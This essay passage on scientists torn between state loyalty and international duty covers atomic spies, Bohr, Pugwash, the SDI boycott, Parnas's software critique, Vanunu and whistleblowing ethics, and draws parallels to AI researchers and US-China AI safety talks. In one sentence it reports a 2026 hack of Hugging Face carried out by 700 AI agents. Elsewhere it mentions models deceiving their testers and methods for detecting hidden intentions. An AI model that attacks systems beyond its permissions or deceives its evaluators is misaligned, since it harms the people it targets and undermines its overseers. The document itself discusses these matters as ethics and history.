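If q is 10%, the probability that at least one of ten scientists lets the secret out is 65%, and with fifty scientists it is 99.5%. The outcome depends on the most confident scientist, who may not be the best informed. These numbers are invented, but several scientists did act alone. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) guessed that perhaps ten unidentified Western scientists had, like Fuchs and the British physicist Alan Nunn May, risked prison to pass nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, with no thought of money. A scientist in Hall's position should therefore ask why colleagues who share his fears have not leaked the secret themselves.

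Hall could fairly have replied that the US government was gambling too, since it built the bomb in secret without consulting its voters or its Soviet allies, who were doing most of the fighting against Germany. But voters could at least remove Truman once they learned what he had done, while nobody could hold Hall to account for a decision they did not know he had made.

It also matters who received the secrets. They went to Stalin's intelligence service, and Beria then used them in the Soviet bomb project, which he ran with prison labour. Fuchs told his interrogators that he had come to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did, but by then he could not take back the information he had passed on.

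None of this shows that spying on one's own government is always wrong. Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor in Berlin, passed reports on German weapons research to Britain, and hardly anyone thinks he was obliged to keep Hitler's secrets. He was helping to defeat a murderous government that allowed no lawful opposition. Hall lived under a government that tolerated some dissent, even in wartime, and he gave information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, where dissent was suppressed.

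### Bohr's attempt to persuade governments

Niels Bohr also feared that a secret American bomb would start an arms race and wanted the Soviet Union to know about the bomb. An essay in The New York Review of Books recounts his escape from occupied Denmark in 1943. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell Stalin that the bomb project existed, before anyone used the weapon, and to invite him to discuss controlling it. Bohr did not propose telling Stalin how to build one.

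Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but that September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked anything to the Russians. Churchill suggested locking him up. But Bohr had been careful. When Kapitsa wrote to invite him to Moscow, Bohr showed the letter to British officials and cleared his reply with them. In late 1945 Beria's service sent a physicist to Copenhagen with a list of questions about the bomb. Bohr told the authorities about the visit and limited his answers to what the Americans had already published.

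In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Bohr made his wartime views public and asked for an "open world" in which countries shared scientific and technical information freely. Oppenheimer, quoted in johnw's *Bohr sees a second chance and ups*, recalled that Bohr wanted to protect people's privacy but thought anything that might threaten the world's security must be open to the world. The Korean War began two weeks after the letter. The letter did not appear in Russian until 1985, according to Suvorov's *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (1985).

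Bohr's failure left the decision with people who could still change their minds, though a defender of Hall could say it proves that asking permission was useless. The spying also weakened Bohr's proposal. Stalin already knew about the bomb and knew that his allies were hiding it from him, so telling him would have been less of a gesture of trust than Bohr supposed.

Einstein was also an internationalist who wanted to keep the secret of the atomic bomb. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he opposed giving it to the Soviet Union or even the United Nations, and would have entrusted it only to a world government, which did not yet exist.

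### How the Pugwash meetings worked

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Nine other scientists signed it, including Rotblat, but none from the Soviet Union. The signatories wrote as human beings rather than as members of a nation or creed. They warned that governments would ignore any ban on hydrogen bombs once a war had started, so the world had to stop making war. They also called on scientists to "assemble in conference to appraise the perils".

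The first conference took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for it. Twenty-two people came from ten countries, including seven Americans and three Soviet scientists. Szilard and Rabinowitch, who had led the protests in Chicago, were among them. The organisers invited people as individuals rather than as national delegates, and kept reporters out of the discussions. Participants could therefore try out a proposal without committing their governments to it, then take it home to officials they knew.

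Rotblat ran the organisation as secretary-general until 1973 and later became its president. He had moved his research from nuclear physics to the medical uses of radiation. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### Whether Pugwash influenced the treaties

The evidence that Pugwash helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water is weaker than historians often suggest. The American and Soviet governments had been stuck on how to check for underground tests, because the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, scientists from both countries proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that would need few visits. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that December offering to accept some of these stations, so the idea certainly reached both leaders.

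But the leaders could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out of the treaty, even though Pugwash had proposed a way to monitor them. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout probably did more than Pugwash's proposal to bring about the ban they signed.

The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two missile-defence sites. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would provoke the other side into building more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical at first. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that these meetings, and a smaller Soviet–American study group that grew out of them, gradually changed Soviet thinking.

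If the Pugwash scientists did persuade Soviet leaders of the case against missile defence, it took a long time. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told President Johnson that defence was moral and attack was not. By 1972 Soviet leaders had also seen how poorly their own system worked and how much it might cost to match an American one. The scientists had probably made the argument familiar in Moscow before the government had its own reasons to accept it.

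### The charge that Soviet participants spoke for their state

The staff of a US Senate subcommittee complained in 1961 that Pugwash served Soviet propaganda. Soviet participants needed official approval to travel and rarely contradicted their government in public, so they were not the free individuals the rules implied. Some Americans were also close to their government. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before he became Kennedy's science adviser, but he could criticise his government at home without losing his passport.

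This is a serious objection to treating a joint statement as the independent judgement of world science, but a weak one to holding the meetings, since a Soviet scientist whom officials trusted was more useful in Moscow than one they ignored. The best example is Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Frank von Hippel, in an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), credits him with opening Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. In 1986 American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, 24 years after the proposal in London. Velikhov could give outsiders access to closely guarded sites without betraying anyone because he had persuaded the government first.

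### Rotblat's oath

In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat proposed a voluntary oath for scientists, modelled on the one doctors take. He welcomed a similar pledge by American students not to use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment" and to consider the ethics of their work before acting.

An oath like this could prompt a young researcher to think before taking a job, and she could cite it when a manager asks for work she finds wrong. But it would not have settled the cases Rotblat knew best. He could have sworn it in 1939, since he intended the bomb only to deter Hitler, and Hall could have sworn it sincerely on his way to meet Kurnakov. Unlike doctors, most scientists also have no licence that they could lose for misconduct.

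### Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety

The closest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, joined later. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that participants at the 2024 Beijing meeting compared their task with the scientific coordination that had helped avert nuclear war.

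| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines", such as no AI system that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof from developers that their systems will not cross the red lines, and research on verification |
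| Shanghai, July 2025 | Assurance that advanced systems will stay under human control |
| London, April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Signatories of the London statement wrote that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They warned that terrorists and other non-state groups would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments to require tests before release, delay dangerous models under a binding legal agreement, and share warnings of attacks across borders. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. Both governments can support action against terrorists without conceding anything to each other. The Beijing red lines were more demanding because they would restrict what the leading developers themselves could build.

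Five months later, the two governments agreed on an official AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The channel resembles the warning system the scientists had asked for, but nothing published shows that officials got the idea from them. Officials may have been influenced more by events such as the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which 700 OpenAI agents carried out, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described these gaps.

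Many Pugwash scientists had built bombs or advised the governments that owned them. The best-known participants in the AI dialogues are university scientists, but companies build the most powerful models. A statement on AI is less likely to change anything if the people who could carry it out do not take part.

### Rules that limit contact

American export rules generally don't cover published research, but giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Researchers often avoid more than the law requires. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Ren Mengye of New York University said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A study of 1.4 million publications, cited in the same article, found that joint Chinese and American work on AI peaked in 2019.

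In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced rules that would have excluded Huawei and other institutions under US sanctions. They withdrew the rules four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) nevertheless ended funding for Chinese scholars to attend, and the association stopped recognising the conference's papers. Some Chinese scientists then decided not to submit work because they feared that doing so would hurt their careers. China also restricts foreign travel by AI staff, which makes meetings harder still.

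Security officials have some reason to be cautious. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defend the government talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see the same advantage for their side. A scientist who attends in good faith may be talking to someone who has to report the conversation.

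### Where exchange becomes disclosure

A researcher can be loyal to humanity without betraying her state as long as she shares only what she is free to share. She can publish, argue for a treaty, refuse to build a weapon, or tell a foreign colleague that her own government's policy is dangerous. A government that calls this disloyal is asking for more than citizens owe. Disclosing information that others entrusted to her on condition that she keep it secret needs a much stronger justification, because she is overriding a decision that was not hers alone.

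The kind of information scientists share matters too. Bohr wanted Stalin to know that the bomb existed, whereas Fuchs told the Soviets how to make it. In AI, a warning that models have begun to deceive their testers helps everyone prepare, while sharing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would give a rival the model itself. Some safety research is hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent an accident but may also make the model a better weapon.

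Suppose the engineer in California finds a way to detect when a model is hiding its intentions, and wants Chinese companies to have it. She should ask her employer to publish it, or ask officials to send it through the new channel. There is a precedent, since Jeffrey Ding describes in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) how the United States shared ideas about securing nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. If both refuse, she may think them foolish, and she may be right. That still falls well short of the emergency that could justify sending it secretly to one foreign government. (Telling the public is a different act, which the case of Mordechai Vanunu raises.)

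Critics of internationalism say that it works only if both sides practise it. An American can criticise her government at a conference and return to the same job, but an engineer in Hangzhou may not be able to, and Chinese law may oblige her to help the intelligence services. This is a good reason not to trust her with secrets, but not to avoid her, because the two can still discuss published research and share warnings that don't need to be kept confidential. The American should not press her for answers that could get her into trouble.

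## The academic boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–1986

In 1985 and 1986 thousands of American scientists publicly promised to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Unlike the atomic spies, they betrayed no secrets, but they went further than the Chicago petitioners, who had kept working while they objected. The Pentagon found other researchers, so the boycott is a good test of the replaceability argument.

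### Why the programme wanted universities

In March 1983 Reagan asked the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". Planners imagined layers of sensors and weapons, some in orbit. The weapons would attack Soviet missiles during the few minutes their engines burned, then the warheads during their 20 to 30 minutes in space, and finally any that remained in the last minute or so before impact. Computers would have to tell warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target, because people could not do it fast enough.

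Much of this technology did not exist, so the Pentagon's SDI Organization needed basic research. In the spring of 1985 it began recruiting academics and received about 3,000 inquiries. It then advertised this response as a sign of overwhelming enthusiasm, which provoked opponents into organising the boycott. They suspected that officials wanted to use the reputations of respected universities as well as their ideas.

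### Parnas's case against the software

David Parnas, a software engineer, joined an SDI panel on computing in May 1985. The job paid $1,000 a day, as he recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (Parnas, 1988). He had worked for years on software for Navy aircraft and had no objection to weapons in general. He made up his mind after the panel's first meeting and resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* that he was the first scientist known to have quit after being hired by the SDI office.

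Parnas attached eight short essays to his resignation letter and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds ten tons and twenty tons, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold fifteen, because a small change in load has only a small effect on the bridge. In a program, changing one digit can lead to a sequence of steps that nobody has examined, and a large program has too many possible states to check them all. Programmers therefore make software reliable by testing it under realistic conditions, letting people use it, and fixing what goes wrong.

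None of this was possible for SDI. The programmers would not know what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like to a sensor, and the Soviet Union could change them on the day of an attack. Only a nuclear war could test the system realistically. An attack would also disable unpredictable parts of the computer network, and the battle would be over before anyone could repair a fault.

Parnas then examined the proposed remedies. He had seen mathematical proofs of correctness only for programs of under 500 lines. Programmers can now prove much larger programs correct, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an unknown attack. The artificial intelligence of the time copied experts' rules of thumb, and he doubted that anyone was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight. He wrote that he could not build the system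 even with unlimited resources, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever know whether the software would work, which is a weaker claim than that it would fail. This was enough for his argument because, as he pointed out in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), a country that could not trust its missile defense could not give up nuclear deterrence.

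### The replies from computer scientists

The rest of the panel issued its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), in December 1985. They concluded that suitable software could be built with technology that could be developed in the next several years. They agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors and that a full test was impossible. But the United States had never tested its whole nuclear missile force either. It trusted those missiles because each worked independently, so engineers could judge the rest by testing a few. The panel proposed designing the shield the same way, as groups of satellites that needed little coordination. Tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20%, and engineers could test a loose system in parts and run simulated attacks on it.

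This is a good answer if the parts fail independently. Suppose that 10,000 warheads meet three layers of defence, each of which would stop 80% of them on its own. If the failures are independent, 80 warheads (0.8%) get through. If the same decoy fools all three layers, 2,000 (20%) get through. An enemy would look for such a decoy, and Parnas had already written that software tolerates failures well only when they are predictable and independent.

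Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, debated Parnas at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that year. In *“Star Wars” Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) judged that Parnas made the stronger case, because Seitz explained how to build the system but not how to test whether it met its requirements. Bowyer also noted that people who accept Parnas's argument often think a defence against a handful of warheads is feasible, since designers could add a lot of spare capacity. The argument is therefore strongest against the shield Reagan had described.

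John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was harsher. In a letter of 31 July 1985, he accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy, 1985). A draft in his files, *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), adds that no principle of computer science ruled out the software, and mentions telephone switching as a success. He was right that Parnas had made an engineering judgement rather than proved a theorem. But telephone engineers can correct faults in daily use, and they do not face an enemy trying to crash the network.

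Another reply came from Simon Worden, an assistant to the SDI director, who complained that physicists wrongly thought the aim was a perfect defence, when officials wanted a better way to deter war. Parnas's argument is much weaker against that aim, because a defence that might fail could still make an attacker hesitate. But deterrence was not what Reagan had promised, and in a January 1985 poll, 62% of Americans said a Star Wars system could work.

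### Taking money for work one expects to fail

Several people told Parnas that they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. In his 1985 essays, he said he was no expert on moral questions but asked whether this position was honest, given that the public was paying for a defence. He also thought the project was bad value as a way to fund research, because the officials handing out the money could not judge the work.

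By 1987 Parnas was less tentative. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he described scientists who told him SDI was "good for my laboratory" even though they knew Reagan's version of it wasn't real. The title of his 1988 essay calls SDI a violation of professional responsibility. According to Stanford University lecture notes, he held that professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore ethics, and must make sure they are solving a real problem, not merely pleasing their superiors.

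Parnas is right about an engineer who hides her doubts. A client usually cannot judge an engineer's work, and is paying for her opinion as well as her labour, so she deceives the client if she conceals her belief that the project will fail. But if she says so and the client still wants the research, she deceives nobody. The White House described SDI's early phase as research to help a later president decide whether to build anything, and a sceptic could honestly help to answer that question. A later code of ethics for software engineers, which Bowyer quotes, requires them to tell a client promptly if they think a project is likely to fail, but does not say that they must then resign.

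Parnas's own sacrifice was modest. He expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised to keep them.

### The pledge

Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drafted the pledge in the spring of 1985. In the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces in part, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and warned that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme just as officials were trying to win more support in Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and urged others to join them.

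By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them most of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In October 1986 the organisers told the Christian Science Monitor that they had signed up nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked physics departments. (The article is quoted on a web page about the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).) In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments reached by a similar pledge had signed it, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

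The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, commissioned a poll of 549 randomly chosen American physicists. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. At least 31% must therefore have disliked the programme but supported the kind of research that the pledge asked them to refuse.

Some signers made a real sacrifice. In The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985), Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, said that the military was "where the money is these days." Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that he was not keen to fund people who outspokenly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Staff at government and industrial laboratories rarely chose who paid for their work, so signing might have meant promising to resign. SDI's opponents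 at these laboratories wrote to Congress asking it to limit the program to exploratory research.

Jack Ruina shared the signers' concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to join them, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (Ruina, 1987). Siekevitz replied, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, that the government also applied political pressure when it decided what to fund. That is true, but it does not help a young physicist who wants an SDI grant when her senior colleagues have all signed and may soon vote on whether to give her a permanent job. The pledge would avoid this problem if people could decline it without penalty, but the organisers could not guarantee that.

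### What happened to SDI

The boycott did not leave the programme short of researchers. Physics Today reported that SDI and the rest of the Pentagon were funding a growing share of physics research while the signatures accumulated. Worden said that only a small percentage of technical and engineering people had signed, and that very little SDI work was basic research anyway. Congress raised SDI's budget every year for the rest of Reagan's presidency, but always gave him less than he requested.

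The pledge may have contributed to those cuts, but so did many other things, including worries about cost and arms control, and nobody can separate its effect from theirs. Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* reported that an American Physical Society study in 1987 also cast doubt on plans to deploy simple defences quickly.

The Clinton administration dropped the SDI name in 1993 and concentrated on defending against smaller attacks. By 2001 the United States had spent about $100 billion on missile defence, by an estimate Bowyer cites. Over about 15 years it had tried 20 times to destroy a target by hitting it directly and succeeded six times, without seriously testing against decoys and other countermeasures. It never built the shield Reagan had described. That fits Parnas's prediction, though software was only one of the obstacles.

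### Norbert Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had faced the replaceability argument alone in 1947. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener published his refusal as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He thought such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

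Yet he admitted that the company could get the paper from the government and that he was protesting only "pro forma". He was glad the paper was out of print because this let him raise the moral issue, and he sent the letter to other scientists so they could think about the issue before they received similar requests.

Wiener was equally frank about the control technology he had helped found. In a passage from *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he wrote that suppressing it would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He advised scientists to explain the work to the public and to choose fields far from war, such as physiology. So he accepted that others would build the missiles but still thought he should not help them.

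### George the chemist and the bandits

The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the same problem with a story in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably advance the research faster.

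Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being it produces, so they seem bound to tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted this was the right answer. He rejected what he called negative responsibility, the idea that George is as responsible for what he lets another chemist do as for what he does himself. He also thought George's opposition to these weapons was one of the commitments that made him who he was. If George had to drop it whenever other people's plans made that useful, he would lose his integrity.

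A utilitarian could also question the older chemist's reasoning. If George takes the job, his rival still needs one and may work just as zealously at another weapons laboratory. George slows the research overall only if zealous chemists outnumber the jobs of this kind.

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, noted that the older chemist's reasoning would also excuse a hired assassin or a torturer, since someone else would do those jobs too. Few people take the excuse seriously in those cases, but Glover thought it very hard to refute if one judges acts mainly by their consequences. He separated this excuse from another, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each plainly does harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl,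 the villagers still all go hungry, though none of them could notice what any one bandit took. Glover concluded that each bandit is answerable for a share of the harm, however small it looks.

An engineer therefore cannot excuse herself by saying that her team is large. A better excuse is that someone else would do the work if she refused. If one bandit stays home and another takes the same beans, the villagers lose just as much. Anyone who rejects this excuse must either agree with Williams that more than the outcome matters or show that the substitute would not fully replace her.

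### How much one refusal delays a project

Suppose that 100 equally productive researchers would finish a project in 60 months. (All the numbers here are invented.) If one of them refuses to take part, the delay in months is roughly

[v + (1 − s) × (60 − v)] ÷ 100

where v is the number of months her post stays empty and s is her substitute's output as a fraction of hers.

| Situation | Assumptions | Delay |
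|---|---|---|
| The substitute is nearly as good | Post empty for 2 months; substitute 95% as productive | 1.5 days |
| Talent is scarce | Post empty for 12 months; substitute 60% as productive | 9 days |
| Talent is scarce and everyone must wait for her part | Her part would take her 12 months; the project finds a substitute after 12 months, who needs 20 | 20 months |
| Thirty refuse together | The project can find only 10 substitutes, each 80% as productive | 17 months, or 17 days per refuser |

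The formula gives the first two results. Even when talent is scarce, one person's refusal delays the project by only nine days, because 99 other people keep working. If the others cannot proceed without her, the project loses 12 months looking for a substitute and another 8 because the substitute is slower. Hardly anyone is in this position, but Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that had inspired SDI, may have been close to it when he resigned from the Livermore weapons laboratory, as The Scientist's *So They Say* recounts.

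When 30 people refuse, the 70 who stay and the 10 substitutes do the work of 78, so the project takes about 77 months. The average delay of 17 days per refuser is misleading because each person controls only her own decision, and its effect depends on how many others refuse. If 29 others have already refused and the substitutes have run out, her refusal delays the project by a month. If she refuses alone, a substitute replaces her and the delay is under four days.

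### What a pledge changes and where it fails

A pledge can therefore make each refusal count for more, by leaving fewer people to replace those who refuse and by letting people see how many others have refused. It does this only if the signers are a large share of the people who could do the work. The 6,500 scientists who had signed against SDI by May 1986 were too small a share, since companies and weapons laboratories could do most of the work without them. Some signers would never have applied for the money, so their refusal removed nobody from the project.

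But the signers also wanted to influence opinion. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that they could have refused the money silently if refusing it had been their only aim. Someone else could do a signer's research, but that would not cancel out her public statement that the programme was a mistake. Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist, criticised SDI officials for treating participation in the research as support for the programme. If they did, a sceptical professor who took a grant still helped their political case, and declining it removed that help even if a colleague got the money. The Pentagon's panel finished its report without Parnas, but people who followed the debate knew that an experienced military software engineer had left because he did not believe in the project.

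As in Chicago, the scientists' expertise covered only part of their case. The pledge combined a scientific judgement, that SDI was technically dubious, with a political one, that it was dangerous. A reader could not tell from a signature which judgement had persuaded the signer.

A boycott can also make a project worse by removing its most careful people. In the example, suppose that 40 of the 100 researchers would report a serious fault, and that all 30 who refuse are among those 40. If none of the substitutes would report it, the proportion who would falls from 40% to 12.5% (10 of 80). The project finishes 17 months later, with fewer people willing to report its faults. Parnas complained that every member of the SDI panel stood to profit if the programme continued. When he left, the panel lost the member most willing to tell the Pentagon that the software could not be trusted.

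How much that loss matters depends on why the work is wrong. The SDI signers thought the programme was dangerous because it would speed up the arms race however careful the engineers were, so they had little reason to stay and improve it. The AI researchers who signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons could say much the same. But if the engineer in California accepts that the military may use her model and fears only that it will do so before anyone has tested it properly, she has a much stronger reason to stay, at least while her managers let her do the testing.

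## Mordechai Vanunu and whistleblowers at AI companies

The scientists who boycotted SDI objected to a publicly known programme, but Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, revealed one that his government would not admit existed. In 1986 he gave a British newspaper photographs and descriptions of a plant that made material for atomic bombs. Israeli agents abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

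Vanunu went to the press, a step the Chicago scientists had decided against when they raised their objections before Hiroshima. Some employees of AI companies now have legal protection for milder disclosures, but it helps them little once their work is classified.

### What Vanunu disclosed

Vanunu started work in the 1970s at the nuclear centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert, after promising to keep its secrets. In 1985, shortly before he lost his job there, he smuggled in a camera and took nearly 60 photographs, many showing an underground factory where Israel extracted plutonium for weapons. He then travelled to Australia, joined a church in Sydney and told people he met about the plant. One of them contacted the *Sunday Times*.

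The Sunday Times brought Vanunu to London in September 1986. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had once worked on British nuclear weapons, questioned him at length and believed him. From the amount of plutonium Vanunu described, the newspaper's advisers calculated that Israel could have made 100 to 200 bombs, far more than most outsiders had thought.

Before the article appeared on 5 October, an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, befriended Vanunu in London and persuaded him to travel to Rome. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel. He revealed the abduction by writing on his palm that he had been seized in Rome and pressing his hand against the window of a police vehicle.

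A court tried Vanunu in secret and convicted him of treason and espionage. He spent more than 11 years in solitary confinement, in a cell about three metres by two, according to The Online Citizen's *The man who told the truth the world already knew* (2026). Israel released him in 2004 but has never let him leave the country, and it renewed the restrictions on him in July 2024.

### The citizen and the employee

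Vanunu's defenders say Israelis were entitled to know what he revealed, because voters could not judge a nuclear arsenal that their government would neither confirm nor deny. Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 had given newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, made a similar case. In *Statement on behalf of Mordechai Vanunu*, he asked whether the citizens of a democracy, and other nations too, did not deserve the truth. Unlike Theodore Hall, who gave secrets to one foreign government, Vanunu told everyone at once and under his own name. He had reason to use a foreign newspaper, because Israel's military censor could have stopped an Israeli one from publishing the story.

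Vanunu's critics say he broke a promise that his colleagues and his country relied on. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel in 1973, and successive Israeli governments thought an undeclared nuclear arsenal would deter another war without pushing Arab states to build their own bombs. The critics object that a technician overrode a choice made by an elected government. Besides revealing that the arsenal existed, he disclosed figures and processes that could have helped an enemy estimate Israel's capabilities.

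The consequences do not clearly support either reading. Foreign newspapers had reported for years that Israel probably had the bomb, so Vanunu mainly revealed how large the programme was. Nobody has shown that his disclosure led to an attack on Israel. But it didn't produce much open debate either, and Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

Vanunu needed the engineering details to support his story about the arsenal. Those details and his photographs persuaded Barnaby, and without them the newspaper would have had only a stranger's word. But voters had no use for details of plutonium extraction, and a whistleblower's proof is often the most dangerous part of what he discloses. Vanunu could have reduced that danger by showing everything to an expert and asking the newspaper to print less.

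One can think Vanunu guilty and still object to how Israel treated him. In a letter reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel Should Allow Vanunu to Emigrate*, Charles Ferguson and Frank von Hippel conceded that he had broken Israeli law, but asked Israel to let him emigrate because he had served his sentence.

### Rotblat's plan to protect informants

Barnaby asked in *Scientists, Whistle-Blowers and the Vanunu Affair* whether scientists abroad should help a whistleblower whom a government puts on trial. Joseph Rotblat thought they should. In 1996 he attended a conference that called for Vanunu's release and described him as "not a traitor, but a whistleblower", according to JTA's *Nobel laureate calls on Israel to release Vanunu from prison*. Rotblat told the meeting that Vanunu's sentence did not fit the crime.

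In a text held by the Los Alamos Study Group, Rotblat proposed a larger scheme, which he called societal verification. It would encourage citizens to report attempted violations of a ban on nuclear weapons to an international authority. Inspectors might miss a few hidden bombs or a small laboratory, but the people involved would know about them. The treaty would make reporting both a duty and a legal right, so a scientist who reported her own government could not lawfully be imprisoned for it. Rotblat admitted that the public would need time to accept the idea.

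The plan would not have covered Vanunu. Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from building nuclear weapons, so he had no breach to report, and he went to a newspaper rather than an international body. Rotblat's support for him must therefore rest on the public's right to know. A government willing to cheat on a treaty may be just as willing to ignore a law that protects informants, so the plan would work best in countries whose courts can overrule their governments.

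An AI treaty would need such informants even more, because satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not whether a company skipped a safety test.

### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George drew up the conditions that The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* calls the standard framework. He wrote them for engineers at private companies. Whistleblowing is permitted if

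1. the organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public,
2. the employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior, and
3. when that failed, she has tried the other channels inside the organisation, up to the board if necessary.

It becomes a duty if, in addition,

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and
5. she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

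De George held that an employee should go to her superiors first, because she owes her employer some loyalty and may be mistaken. He set further conditions for calling disclosure a duty because whistleblowers suffer for it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) lists demotion, bullying, dismissal and prison among the usual results, and gives them as a reason to hesitate before saying anyone is obliged to speak.

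Vanunu does not fit the conditions well. He is not known to have raised his concerns with his superiors, but that would have been pointless because the weapons were government policy, not a fault a manager could correct. He had excellent evidence but little reason to expect that publication would make Israel give up its bombs, so on De George's view he had no duty to publish.

### Davis's appeal to complicity

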